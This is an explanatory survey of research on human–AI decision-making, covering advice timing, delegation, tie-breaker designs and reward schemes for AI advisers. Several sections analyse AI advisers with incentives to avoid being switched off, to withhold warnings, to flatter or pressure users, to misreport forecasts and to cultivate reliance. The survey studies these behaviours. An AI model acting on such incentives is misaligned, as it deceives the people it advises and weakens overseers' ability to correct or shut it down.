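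The rate of change, η, is 0.3 in the main simulations. Suppose a driver starts fully engaged and gets three needless warnings while parking in her own garage. Her engagement falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34. She then meets an unfamiliar hazard that she would handle correctly 30% of the time by herself. A warning raises her chance of handling it correctly to 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 54%. Without the earlier needless warnings, it would have raised her chance to 100%.

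In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the planner's timing led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice. The advantage over constant advice was smaller in a wider set of simulations, at 86.6% against 83.6%. It disappeared when people were right only 80% of the time on familiar cases, because the best policy was then to advise every time. Withholding advice helps only when people rarely need it. Steyvers and Mayer had no behavioral data to test these assumptions, which Mayer's experiment begins to provide.

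### Planning to avoid the off switch

Steyvers and Mayer compare their work to the off-switch problem in AI safety, which is how to design AI systems that let people override or deactivate them. An AI usually can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so one that plans ahead may have a reason to keep people from switching it off. Their planner has such a reason too, even though it is rewarded only for correct decisions, because staying on can lead to more of them.

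This is fairly harmless in the model because the planner can only give or withhold advice, so it can keep people engaged only by staying silent when they don't need help. The model also assumes that the advice is never wrong, which makes losing the person's attention always harmful. With a real AI, people may switch it off because it is bad at the task, and a planner that tried to prevent this would undermine a useful safeguard.

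The model also assumes that people welcome advice that prevents a mistake, but a doctor may resent a correct challenge to her diagnosis. Suppose a warning has a 20% chance of preventing an error today but a 10% chance of making her switch the software off, and that the software would otherwise prevent five more errors this month. On average, giving the warning prevents 0.2 errors today but allows 0.5 later, so the planner withholds it. That may be best for her patients as a whole, but today's patient bears the risk, and neither the doctor nor the patient knows that the software withheld a warning. Designers could make the software always give serious warnings and let doctors review the ones it withholds.

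The risk grows if the planner can do more than choose when to advise. If it could also flatter the doctor or soften bad news, it might learn to do so whenever this kept her from switching it off. If its reward measured how long it was used instead of whether decisions were correct, avoiding being switched off would become part of its goal, whether or not its advice helped her.

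## The case for taking the choice away from the person

Advisers that time or limit their advice still leave people to judge whether to follow it, and some researchers would take that judgment away. They argue that if people are bad at telling good advice from bad, a rule or a trained model should decide whose answer stands, and people should contribute only their own view of the case, where it adds information. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reached this conclusion in a study of radiologists (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and didn't allow for the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew. Unless someone can correct these mistakes, the best system gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with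 AI assistance.

### Who delegates better

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people and an AI at deciding which of them should handle each task. Crowd workers identified the object or animal in each of 100 photographs, choosing from ten options. One group worked alone. Another could hand any photograph to the AI, an image classifier, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer. In a further condition, the AI kept the photographs on which its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and gave the rest to a person.

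| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect routing | 89.9% |

People gained little from being able to delegate, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). When the AI delegated, accuracy came within three points of the ceiling, and only 3 of the 146 people paired with the AI lowered accuracy below what it achieved alone. However, the researchers calculated this result afterward, from the answers of people who had classified all 100 photographs. Nobody classified only the photographs that the AI found difficult, which might have changed how well they did. Schemmer, Vetter and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that learn to delegate, whose reported gains came from simulations with artificial or simplified human answers.

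People might have delegated badly because they disliked the AI or didn't know a good rule. To find out, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 more people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Some received no guidance, some were told to delegate everything they rated below 4, and for others the system did this automatically. With the rule, people delegated about 34% of photographs instead of 13%. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% when they applied the rule themselves, and to 77.5% when the system enforced it.

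The researchers blame a lack of metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one knows. On photographs that fewer than 70% of people identified correctly, average certainty had no clear relation to difficulty. Yet people had some sense of their limits. Without guidance, they were right on 43% of the answers they kept and rated 1 for certainty, and on 87% of those they rated 4. The rule may also have been too simple, because it didn't account for whether the AI was likely to be right about the photographs that people found hard. In a later study, telling people after each photograph whether they and the AI had been right didn't improve their delegation.

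### Two separate answers and a tie-breaker

Delegation by the AI depends on a reliable confidence score. Berger and colleagues propose a design that doesn't need one, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI answer the same case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. Suppose that errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy, p_H, while the AI's accuracy is p_A. Then

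$$\text{accuracy}=p_H\,p_A+p_H(1-p_A)\,p_H+(1-p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, as in the earlier example, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. This is better than the AI alone or the weak sorter of advice (78.8%), but worse than the fairly good sorter (85%).

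In the joint-accuracy formula, the tie-breaker acts like an advised person with a hit rate of p_H and a false-alarm rate of 1 − p_H, here 0.7 and 0.3. The design therefore relies on skill at judging the case, which a trained professional is more likely to have than skill at judging advice.

Berger and colleagues tested the design on recorded answers from 10 datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled gain was 4.45 points.

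The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. On average, out of every 100 cases, only the AI was right in about 21 and only the person was right in about 13. Advised people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where only it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right, so they got about 17.5 of these cases right. Tie-breakers chose the correct answer in 71% of the cases where only the AI was right and 47% of those where only the person was, so they got about 21 right. They were worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, but in these disagreements the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

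Part of this advantage comes from extra labor, because the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote among three people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than such a vote across six datasets and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The choice of tie-breaker also matters. The least accurate third of people gained 17 points over ordinary advice when their tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. With a tie-breaker from the least accurate third, people at every level of accuracy did slightly worse than with advice.

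Ordinary advice can lead to more accurate decisions than the tree when people are poor at the task. When judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. According to the formula, the tree would be only about 70% accurate, whereas someone who accepted all the advice would be 87% accurate. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or similar help. The tree did better in 11 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three, all of which used these reviews.

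The analysis also favors ordinary advice when people and the AI are both only moderately accurate, because even modest skill at judging advice then beats a mediocre tie-breaker. When the AI is more accurate than people, advice can do better simply because people accept most of it. For advice to do better when people are more accurate, they must reject most of it but still recognize the few cases where the AI is right and they are wrong.

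A very accurate AI may do better without the tree. The tree overrules the AI only when two people agree against it. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, two who agree are right about 84% of the time (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)). The tree would lower the accuracy of any AI that is right more often than that. The tree also helps less when people and the AI make the same mistakes, since agreement between them is then weaker evidence that they are right.

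### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

Agarwal and colleagues studied whether a person or the AI should decide at each level of AI confidence. In their fact-checking experiment, the AI gives a calibrated probability, x, that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If a person sees x and then decides, they are right with probability V(x). The best accuracy available at that level of confidence is

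$$W(x)=\max\{V(x),\;x,\;1-x\}$$

The researchers call V a "sufficient statistic" because a designer who has measured it doesn't need to know anything else about how people use the AI. This holds if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases the AI decides. The designer can then predict the results of many policies without testing each one.

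Someone who perfectly combined the AI's probability with their own knowledge would never do worse than the AI, so automating any decision would not improve accuracy. The argument for automation here therefore depends entirely on people making mistakes.

To measure V, the researchers asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, with web search and a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The best policy was to automate those cases and give people the rest, along with the AI's exact probability. The researchers then tested this and other policies on new participants.

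| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with AI | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest with AI | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were close. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, and people improved on that once they stopped overruling it when it was confident. Once the system had divided the cases, showing people the AI's probability added almost nothing. Automation also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

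Better AI leaves people less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements of V to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the model's probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The model's true accuracy may also be higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

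### Narrowing the options

A less drastic approach lets people make every decision but removes the options that the AI considers worst. Researchers first tried this in classification, where the person picks from a short list of possible answers. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended it to series of decisions, using the wildfire game described earlier. Players saw a grid of forest and chose which burning square to put out next. The AI scored each square from 0 to 1, and the system allowed only those close to the best:

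$$\text{allowed actions}=\{a:\;q(a)+u\ge q_{\text{best}}-\varepsilon\}$$

Here q(a) is the AI's score for action a, q_best is the highest score, and u is a small random boost. The person can always choose the highest-scoring action, and ε sets how much other choice they have. When ε is 1, they can choose any action, and when it is near 0, they can usually choose only the highest-scoring one. With ε at 0.1 and scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.6, the person would normally choose between the top two.

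The best setting in the game was around 0.1, which left players little freedom but let them outperform the AI. They didn't need to know when to trust it, because the system had already removed its lowest-ranked options and they could use their own judgment when the remaining options were close.

To find the best ε, the system tries a range of values, discards those that produce poor results and searches more finely among the rest. The random boost helps because it makes average performance change gradually with ε, so a poor result at one value suggests that nearby values will also do poorly. If the search succeeds, the person should do at least as well on average as either party alone, because the two ends of the range correspond to each party acting alone. But the search can require many games. Straitouri and colleagues allowed 30,000 in their illustration, which used recorded results. They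 also caution that they tested only a toy game and used the same ε in every situation.

Narrowing the options could do more harm in medicine. A doctor may learn from talking with a patient that the AI's preferred drugs are unsuitable, but if the system has removed the right drug from the list, she can't prescribe it. An override button would solve this, but it would also give her back the decision about when to rely on the AI.

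### Who has the last word

With a tie-breaker, a person always approves the final decision, but the AI and a colleague can outvote the person who saw the patient. With narrowed options, the person makes the final choice, but from a list that the AI controls. When the AI delegates, or a system automates the cases where the AI is confident, people make the final decision only on the cases they receive. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces human control, but suggest that people might find their work more interesting if the AI took the routine cases.

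Defenders of human control object that an algorithm can't be held accountable for its mistakes. A hospital could accept responsibility for the rule it chose, but no doctor would have examined the scans that the software cleared, so a patient who wanted an explanation would have nobody to ask. The tie-breaker design reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a doctor gave the right diagnosis and was outvoted, it would be odd to hold her responsible for the error, and the colleague who broke the tie may have seen only the scan.

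The law may also rule out some of these designs. A bank that automatically refused loans whenever its model was confident could violate the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. A fixed list of options would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, once that requirement applies. Such rules may reduce accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the best policy that left every decision to people was to show them the AI's probability, and it was 2.6 points less accurate than automating the cases where the AI was confident.

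### Effort and changing conditions

People may also work less carefully if they don't make the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization that wants its staff to investigate their options. The organization may do better to give staff authority, and even to invest less in making its AI reliable, because this motivates them to investigate. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's probability reduced people's effort by about a tenth but hardly affected the quality of their own judgments. But those participants still made the final decision on every case they received, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a colleague or a rule can overrule them.

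Another objection is that a fixed rule doesn't adapt when conditions change, whereas a person might notice the change and adjust. Supporters of routing reply that designers can update the rule. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the AI's probabilities as the data slowly shift. Fügener and colleagues also tested delegation by the AI on blurrier photographs than the AI was trained on. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people working alone got 48% right. Delegation still beat both at any confidence threshold below 0.95, and it reached about 63% at the best threshold.

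This is reassuring only when the AI becomes less confident as it gets worse. If the updated readmission software made confident mistakes about elderly patients, a system that automated confident cases would stop sending those patients to the doctor, so she could not notice the mistakes. With a tie-breaker, she would still assess every patient, and a sudden rise in disagreements about elderly ones would be a warning. A hospital that preferred automation could get a similar warning by sending doctors a random sample of the confident cases, though this would use up some of the time it had saved.

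## The case for removing an adviser's reasons to influence the person

A person deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer needs it to be the AI's best estimate. But if an adviser's reward depends on what the person does after reading its message, the adviser may earn more by sending a message that changes the person's choice, even when the change is for the worse. Some researchers would therefore design the reward, or the training, so that the adviser gains nothing by influencing the person's choice. Much of the theory comes from economics and concerns human experts who work for a fee. It applies to AI systems to the extent that training finds the behavior that earns the most reward.

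### Three rewards for the same advice

Suppose a dermatologist and her software disagree about a kind of rash that she knows well. In such disagreements, she is right 60% of the time, the software is right 30% of the time, and both are wrong 10% of the time. She adopts the software's diagnosis 20% of the time if it is stated plainly and 80% of the time if it is stated forcefully. The table shows the software's average reward under three ways of awarding a point.

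| The software earns a point when | Plain message | Forceful message |
|---|---|---|
| Its own diagnosis is right | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The final diagnosis is right | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| The dermatologist adopts its diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The dermatologist is twice as likely to be right, and the forceful message is the better choice only for an adviser rewarded for being followed. A company can create this reward unintentionally, for instance by judging its product on how many suggestions users accept.

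A reward for the final diagnosis discourages pressure here, but the software's reward still depends on her choice. If the software were right 60% of the time and she 30%, the forceful message would earn 0.54 and the plain one 0.36, so the software would gain by sounding surer than it should. A reward for the software's own accuracy gives it no incentive to pressure her in either case, but also no incentive to present its diagnosis in a way that helps her decide. This reward is neutral only if someone eventually checks the software's diagnosis whatever she does, which is often impossible when the advice concerns what to do.

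### What a biased adviser can credibly say

People who know that an adviser is biased can discount its advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such an adviser can still convey. In a simple case of their model, software can measure the severity of a patient's illness, t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It advises a doctor who doesn't know t and chooses how intensively to treat, a. Her loss is (a − t)², so she wants the treatment to match the severity. The software's loss is (a − t − b)², so it does best when she overtreats slightly, by an amount b, perhaps because its maker also sells the drug. The software's messages don't directly affect either loss and nobody can verify them, which economists call cheap talk.

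Exact reports can't be credible. If the doctor believed the reported number, the software would do better by reporting t + b. If she subtracted b, it would do better by adding more. But she may still be able to believe a vaguer message, such as "mild" or "severe".

Let x be the severity at which the software switches from one word to the other. A doctor who hears "mild" knows only that t lies between 0 and x, so she chooses the midpoint, x/2. If she hears "severe", she chooses (1 + x)/2. At the boundary itself, the software must do equally well with either word, since otherwise it would switch earlier or later. Its preferred treatment there, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two choices:

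$$x+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2}+\frac{1+x}{2}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

The boundary has to be above 0, so b must be below 1/4. With a larger bias, no message from the software could inform the doctor. With b = 0.05, the boundary is 0.4, and she chooses 0.2 or 0.7. At this bias, the software could use at most three messages, with boundaries at 2/15 and 7/15. If b fell to 0.01, it could use up to seven.

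The doctor's average squared error is about 0.083 with no advice, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. The software's average loss is always hers plus b², so its lack of credibility hurts it too. With three messages it loses about 0.018, but if it could commit to reporting t exactly, it would lose only 0.0025. The maker could therefore gain by removing the software's bias, or by letting outsiders verify that its reports are honest. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and confirmed the theorem.

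These calculations assume that the doctor knows b and reasons perfectly. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts pandered to options that decision-makers already favored, and the decision-makers only partly discounted the recommendations. Most participants were somewhat reluctant to lie, which the simple theory leaves out. Chung and Harbaugh conclude that making experts' incentives transparent can improve communication but may not produce unbiased advice. Users of AI often lack this transparency, because few know what reward a system's developers trained it on.

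### Advisers with a reputation to protect

An adviser that people consult repeatedly can lose influence by lying. In Sobel's 1985 model, the client doesn't know whether the adviser shares her interests or opposes them. An opposed adviser tells the truth while little is at stake, to keep its influence for later. If lying today would gain it 1 point but lose it the chance to gain 5 next month, it is honest today and lies next month. Reputation therefore delays the harm without removing the adviser's reason to cause it, and a long record of good advice may come from either kind of adviser.

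Reputation can also distort advice from an expert who doesn't care what the client does. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models experts whose only aim is to appear well informed. Such an expert can credibly convey which conclusion the evidence favors but not how strongly, and even the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages. If clients took claims of strong evidence as a sign of ability, experts with weak evidence would make the same claims, and clients would learn nothing from them. Software has an advantage because an auditor can compare its stated confidence with outcomes over thousands of cases, and few human consultants leave a record that long.

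Concern for their reputation may also lead experts to leave out useful conditions. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), an expert can say "take this drug" or add "if your blood pressure is high". The condition predicts who will benefit only if the expert is competent, so stating it could help the patient discover that the expert isn't. An expert who would lose more from looking incompetent than gain from looking brilliant may prefer the simple version, even though it is less accurate.

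### Forecasts that nobody tests

Paying an adviser for accuracy seems to avoid these problems. For an ordinary forecast, such as the chance of rain, a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. One example is the quadratic score:

$$S(p,\omega)=2p(\omega)-\sum_{\omega'}p(\omega')^2$$

Here p(ω) is the probability that the forecaster gave the outcome that occurred, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. A forecaster who reports honestly expects to score the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is larger when the outcome is easier to predict.

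Scoring a forecaster on accuracy is harmless for rain, which the forecaster can't affect, but not for advice about actions. Suppose treatment A works with probability 0.6 and treatment B with probability 0.1. A doctor asks an expert for both probabilities, gives the treatment with the better forecast and scores the expert's forecast for that treatment against the result. If the expert is honest, she chooses A, and his expected score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If he tells her that A works with probability 0.05, she chooses B, and his expected score is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. He scores higher because B's failure is easier to predict. The patient never receives A, so nobody discovers the lie, and the chance of a cure falls from 60% to 10%.

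Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest advice from a single expert.

Markets have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy and pays experts for improving on the current forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If he says so, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he didn't improve the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind can't succeed, the company chooses solar, which he believes is the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

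### Repairs and what they cost

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by randomizing. The doctor chooses the treatment at random, giving each one some chance, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the treatment she gave. The division offsets the chance that a forecast goes untested, so the expert expects the same score as if she had tested every forecast. For example, if she gives the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time, an honest expert expects 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34. If he reports 5% for A, his expected score on that forecast falls to −0.085, and his total falls to about 0.74.

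The drawback is that some patients are deliberately given the worse treatment. Even with honest advice, the average chance of a cure is 55% instead of 60%. The doctor could reduce this harm by giving B in only one of every 1,000 cases, but the expert's pay would then depend heavily on a rare case whose score the doctor multiplies by 1,000. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, and that training an AI with tiny probabilities requires enormous amounts of data.

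Another solution is to give the adviser a stake in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that a rule that never rewards dishonest advice must, in effect, give or sell the adviser shares in the client's project. If a share pays $1 when the patient recovers, an adviser who owns one expects $0.60 from recommending A and $0.10 from recommending B. The doctor can also learn the probability of recovery by offering shares at many prices, because the adviser will buy those that cost less than $0.60 and refuse the rest.

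However, the doctor must be able to put a number on everything she cares about, and she gives the expert a positive reason to reveal only the expected value of a treatment's results. A bonus for predicting anything else, such as a particular side effect, would again give the expert a reason to favor predictable treatments. If she consults several experts, she must also prevent them from betting against the project, since they would then profit from bad advice. Shares reward the quality of the final decision, so the adviser still gains from changing her mind whenever it expects to know better.

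Hudson instead makes two or more advisers compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Two honest advisers each expect 0 whichever treatment the doctor chooses, because a more predictable treatment raises both their scores equally. She judges each treatment by its more favorable forecast, so if only one adviser talks A down, she still chooses A, and the liar expects its own score of −0.085 minus the other's 0.52, or about −0.61. If both talk A down, either one can gain 0.61 by telling the truth. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one achieve the result, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

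The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If one adviser knew much more about B than its rival did, it could expect to outscore the rival on B, so it would again have a reason to steer the doctor toward B. Hudson's experiments suggest that competition can work without identical predictions, but they used a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training produced a predictor that steered choices toward predictable outcomes, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early, whereas they continued to improve with zero-sum training.

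An adviser may also care about the decision itself, as when a drug company's software recommends drugs. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for such cases. Chen and colleagues explain that these rules compensate the expert when the client makes a choice the expert likes less. If the company earns $50 more when a doctor prescribes its drug, the doctor could pay it $50 whenever she prescribes the alternative, and the company would have no reason to mislead her. But she would have to know how much the company stands to gain, and few hospitals would want to pay a company when their doctors don't prescribe its drug.

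All these repairs assume that the adviser can't influence the measurement of the outcome. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies what happens when it can, for example when a language model reads an adviser's report and then judges how well the advice turned out. Honest advice remains the adviser's best strategy if

$$\gamma > D+2L\varepsilon$$

γ is how much more the adviser would earn by honesty than by lying if it couldn't affect the judgment. D is what it could gain from the decision itself, L is how strongly its pay depends on the judgment, and ε is how far its own report can shift that judgment. Suppose γ is 0.4, D is 0.3, L is 1 and ε is 0.1. The condition fails, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. If the client pays ten times as much, γ rises to 4 and L to 10, and the condition holds, since 4 is more than 2.3. But if ε is 0.25, the right-hand side is 5.3 and the condition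 fails at any level of pay. Money can outweigh an outside interest but can't make up for an adviser's influence over its own grade. An AI trained on users' ratings may have a great deal of such influence, because the person it advises also does the grading.

### Tracing incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows where such incentives arise. It has nodes for the AI's decisions, for its rewards and for other relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to read from such a graph what an AI could have an incentive to observe or control. If the dermatologist's software earns a point whenever she follows it, the diagram contains the path

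$$\text{message}\rightarrow\text{her beliefs}\rightarrow\text{her decision}\rightarrow\text{reward}$$

When a path in the diagram from the AI's action to its reward passes through the doctor's beliefs, changing those beliefs can be a way for the AI to get more reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive. The same path exists if the AI earns its point for a correct final diagnosis. It disappears if the point depends only on the AI's own diagnosis and the truth, but returns if the hospital checks that diagnosis only when the doctor acts on it. The diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not whether acting on it would help or harm the patient.

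An AI may also have an incentive without acting on it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say an AI has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would increase the reward it receives in training. The AI may never learn the behavior if it has too little data, training or capacity, or if training settles on a different strategy. They use the word "intent" only for systems that seem to reason or plan about how a behavior serves an objective, and they stress that the word implies nothing about a system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. There is no agreed test for intent, so finding the path in a diagram is a reason to test the system but doesn't prove that it manipulates anyone.

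Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model may learn manipulative habits by imitating internet text. Changing the reward wouldn't necessarily remove those habits.

### Leaving out the path through the user's beliefs

Designers can keep a reward and change which of its causes count in training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to write a good reward and easy to do harm on purpose. In training, the AI gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

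$$\text{credit for action } a = U\big(a,\;Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

U is the usual reward, and Z is the delicate part. The calculation uses the value Z would take after a default action, ā, instead of the value it would take after action a.

In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream cone before it melts. The long way round is worth only 1 point because the ice cream melts before the robot arrives. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing in it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the robot's reward for pushing is calculated as if the path were still blocked. Pushing therefore earns nothing, and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot does take the short way, because it still responds to changes it didn't seek.

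For the dermatologist's software, the default could be the plain message, and the delicate part could be her beliefs. The calculation would then assume a 20% chance of adoption whatever the software wrote, so the software would earn no extra reward for forceful language. But good advice also works by changing beliefs, so if the reward were for correct final diagnoses, the software would get no credit for correcting her mistake either. A designer might try to exclude only her trust in the software and credit changes in her beliefs about the rash. However, a single message changes both, and Carroll and colleagues warn that even the boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences is hard to draw.

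Removing an adviser's incentive to influence people also doesn't prevent it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated news service where readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Readers' preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the service chose articles at random. The method is safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Designers also have to estimate what would have happened after the default action, and no experiment can measure this over more than one step without further assumptions.

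### Advisers that correct for a personal AI

Even an adviser whose only aim is an accurate final decision can have a reason to misreport when people also consult another AI. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that can predict what a person's own assistant, such as ChatGPT, will recommend, but doesn't know whether the person will ask it. The adviser's best recommendation is

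$$S_A=r+\frac{1}{r_A}(r-\mu_0)+\Delta\,(r-S_P),\qquad \Delta=\Big(1+\frac{1}{r_A}\Big)\frac{p\,t}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}$$

The adviser's target for the final decision is r, the person's initial guess is μ₀, and the personal AI's recommendation is S_P. The person gives the adviser r_A times as much weight as their own guess and consults the personal AI with probability p. The weight on the personal AI relative to the adviser and the guess combined is t. The last term moves the adviser's recommendation away from r, in the opposite direction from the personal AI's error.

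Suppose a hospital's software correctly predicts 100 admissions, and the planner's own guess is also 100. Her personal AI would predict 90, and there is a 50% chance that she will consult it. She weighs the software's report and her own guess equally, and if she consults the personal AI, she gives it as much weight as both together. If the software reports 100, she settles on 100 without the personal AI and 95 with it, for an average squared error of 12.5. The formula gives a Δ of 0.4, so the software reports 104. She then settles on 102 without the personal AI or 96 with it, which lowers the average squared error to 10. If she were certain to consult the personal AI, the software would report 120, and she would settle on 100.

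The adjustment grows as consultation becomes more likely. It is largest when the person has moderate trust in the personal AI, because the adviser has little to correct when trust is low and too little influence to correct anything when trust is very high. When consultation is uncertain, the adjustment also makes some decisions worse. For example, a planner who never asks her assistant ends up at 102 instead of 100.

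Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simpler version with 69 people who made forecasts for an imaginary city. Their average error was lower with the adjusted advice than with honest advice. Some error remained, partly because participants gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess, and the simpler version didn't account for this. The theory also assumes that people treat each recommendation as an honest estimate. A planner who discovered that the hospital's software had reported 104 when it predicted 100 might start to discount its forecasts, and the software would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

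## How an adviser can build reliance over many conversations

Most of the incentives in the last section arise within a single piece of advice. When people consult the same AI every day, it can also gain by cultivating reliance, which means choosing messages that make them follow it more in future. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this strategy and works out how different safeguards would affect it.

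The model is a response to an old argument that an AI that only gives advice, which researchers call an oracle, is safe because people are always free to ignore it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, define an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and they warn that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Oberman accepts that a person can ignore any one answer, but points out that the share of advice they follow can change over a long relationship. For example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone, even though she is still free to ignore the assistant.

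### Influence that grows with use

The model has two equations:

$$P(x_{t+1})=\varepsilon_t\,D(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,m_t)+(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)$$

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)+(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t$$

The first describes what the person does. Their situation in round t is x_t, and the adviser's message is m_t. T₀ gives the probability of each next situation if the person acts as they would have without the advice, and D gives the probability if they do what the message recommends. The adviser's influence, ε, is the fraction of the time the person follows the advice. If ε is 0.4, the driver takes the recommended turn 40% of the time and otherwise drives the route she had in mind.

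The second equation describes how influence, ε, changes each round. Each message has a strength, η, which is high if the message is flattering or engaging. The message affects only 1 − ε, the share of behavior that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as influence approaches 100%. Disuse removes a share δ of the existing influence each round. If influence is 40%, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, influence rises to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4, or about 45%. If the adviser sent such messages every round, influence would settle at η/(η + δ), or about 83%.

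Steyvers and Mayer's planner also accounted for how its advice would affect people's willingness to listen, but it was rewarded for correct decisions, whereas Oberman's adviser is rewarded for the user's approval.

### When cultivating reliance pays

In each round the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible, which in this model builds no reliance, or send a cultivating message that is slightly less useful. Its reward is

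$$r=q(m)+\alpha\,\varepsilon$$

Here q is the approval users give a message for its content, which is lower by c for a cultivating message than for a helpful answer. The second term is extra approval from reliant users. Oberman assumes that these users question an answer less and so rate it higher.

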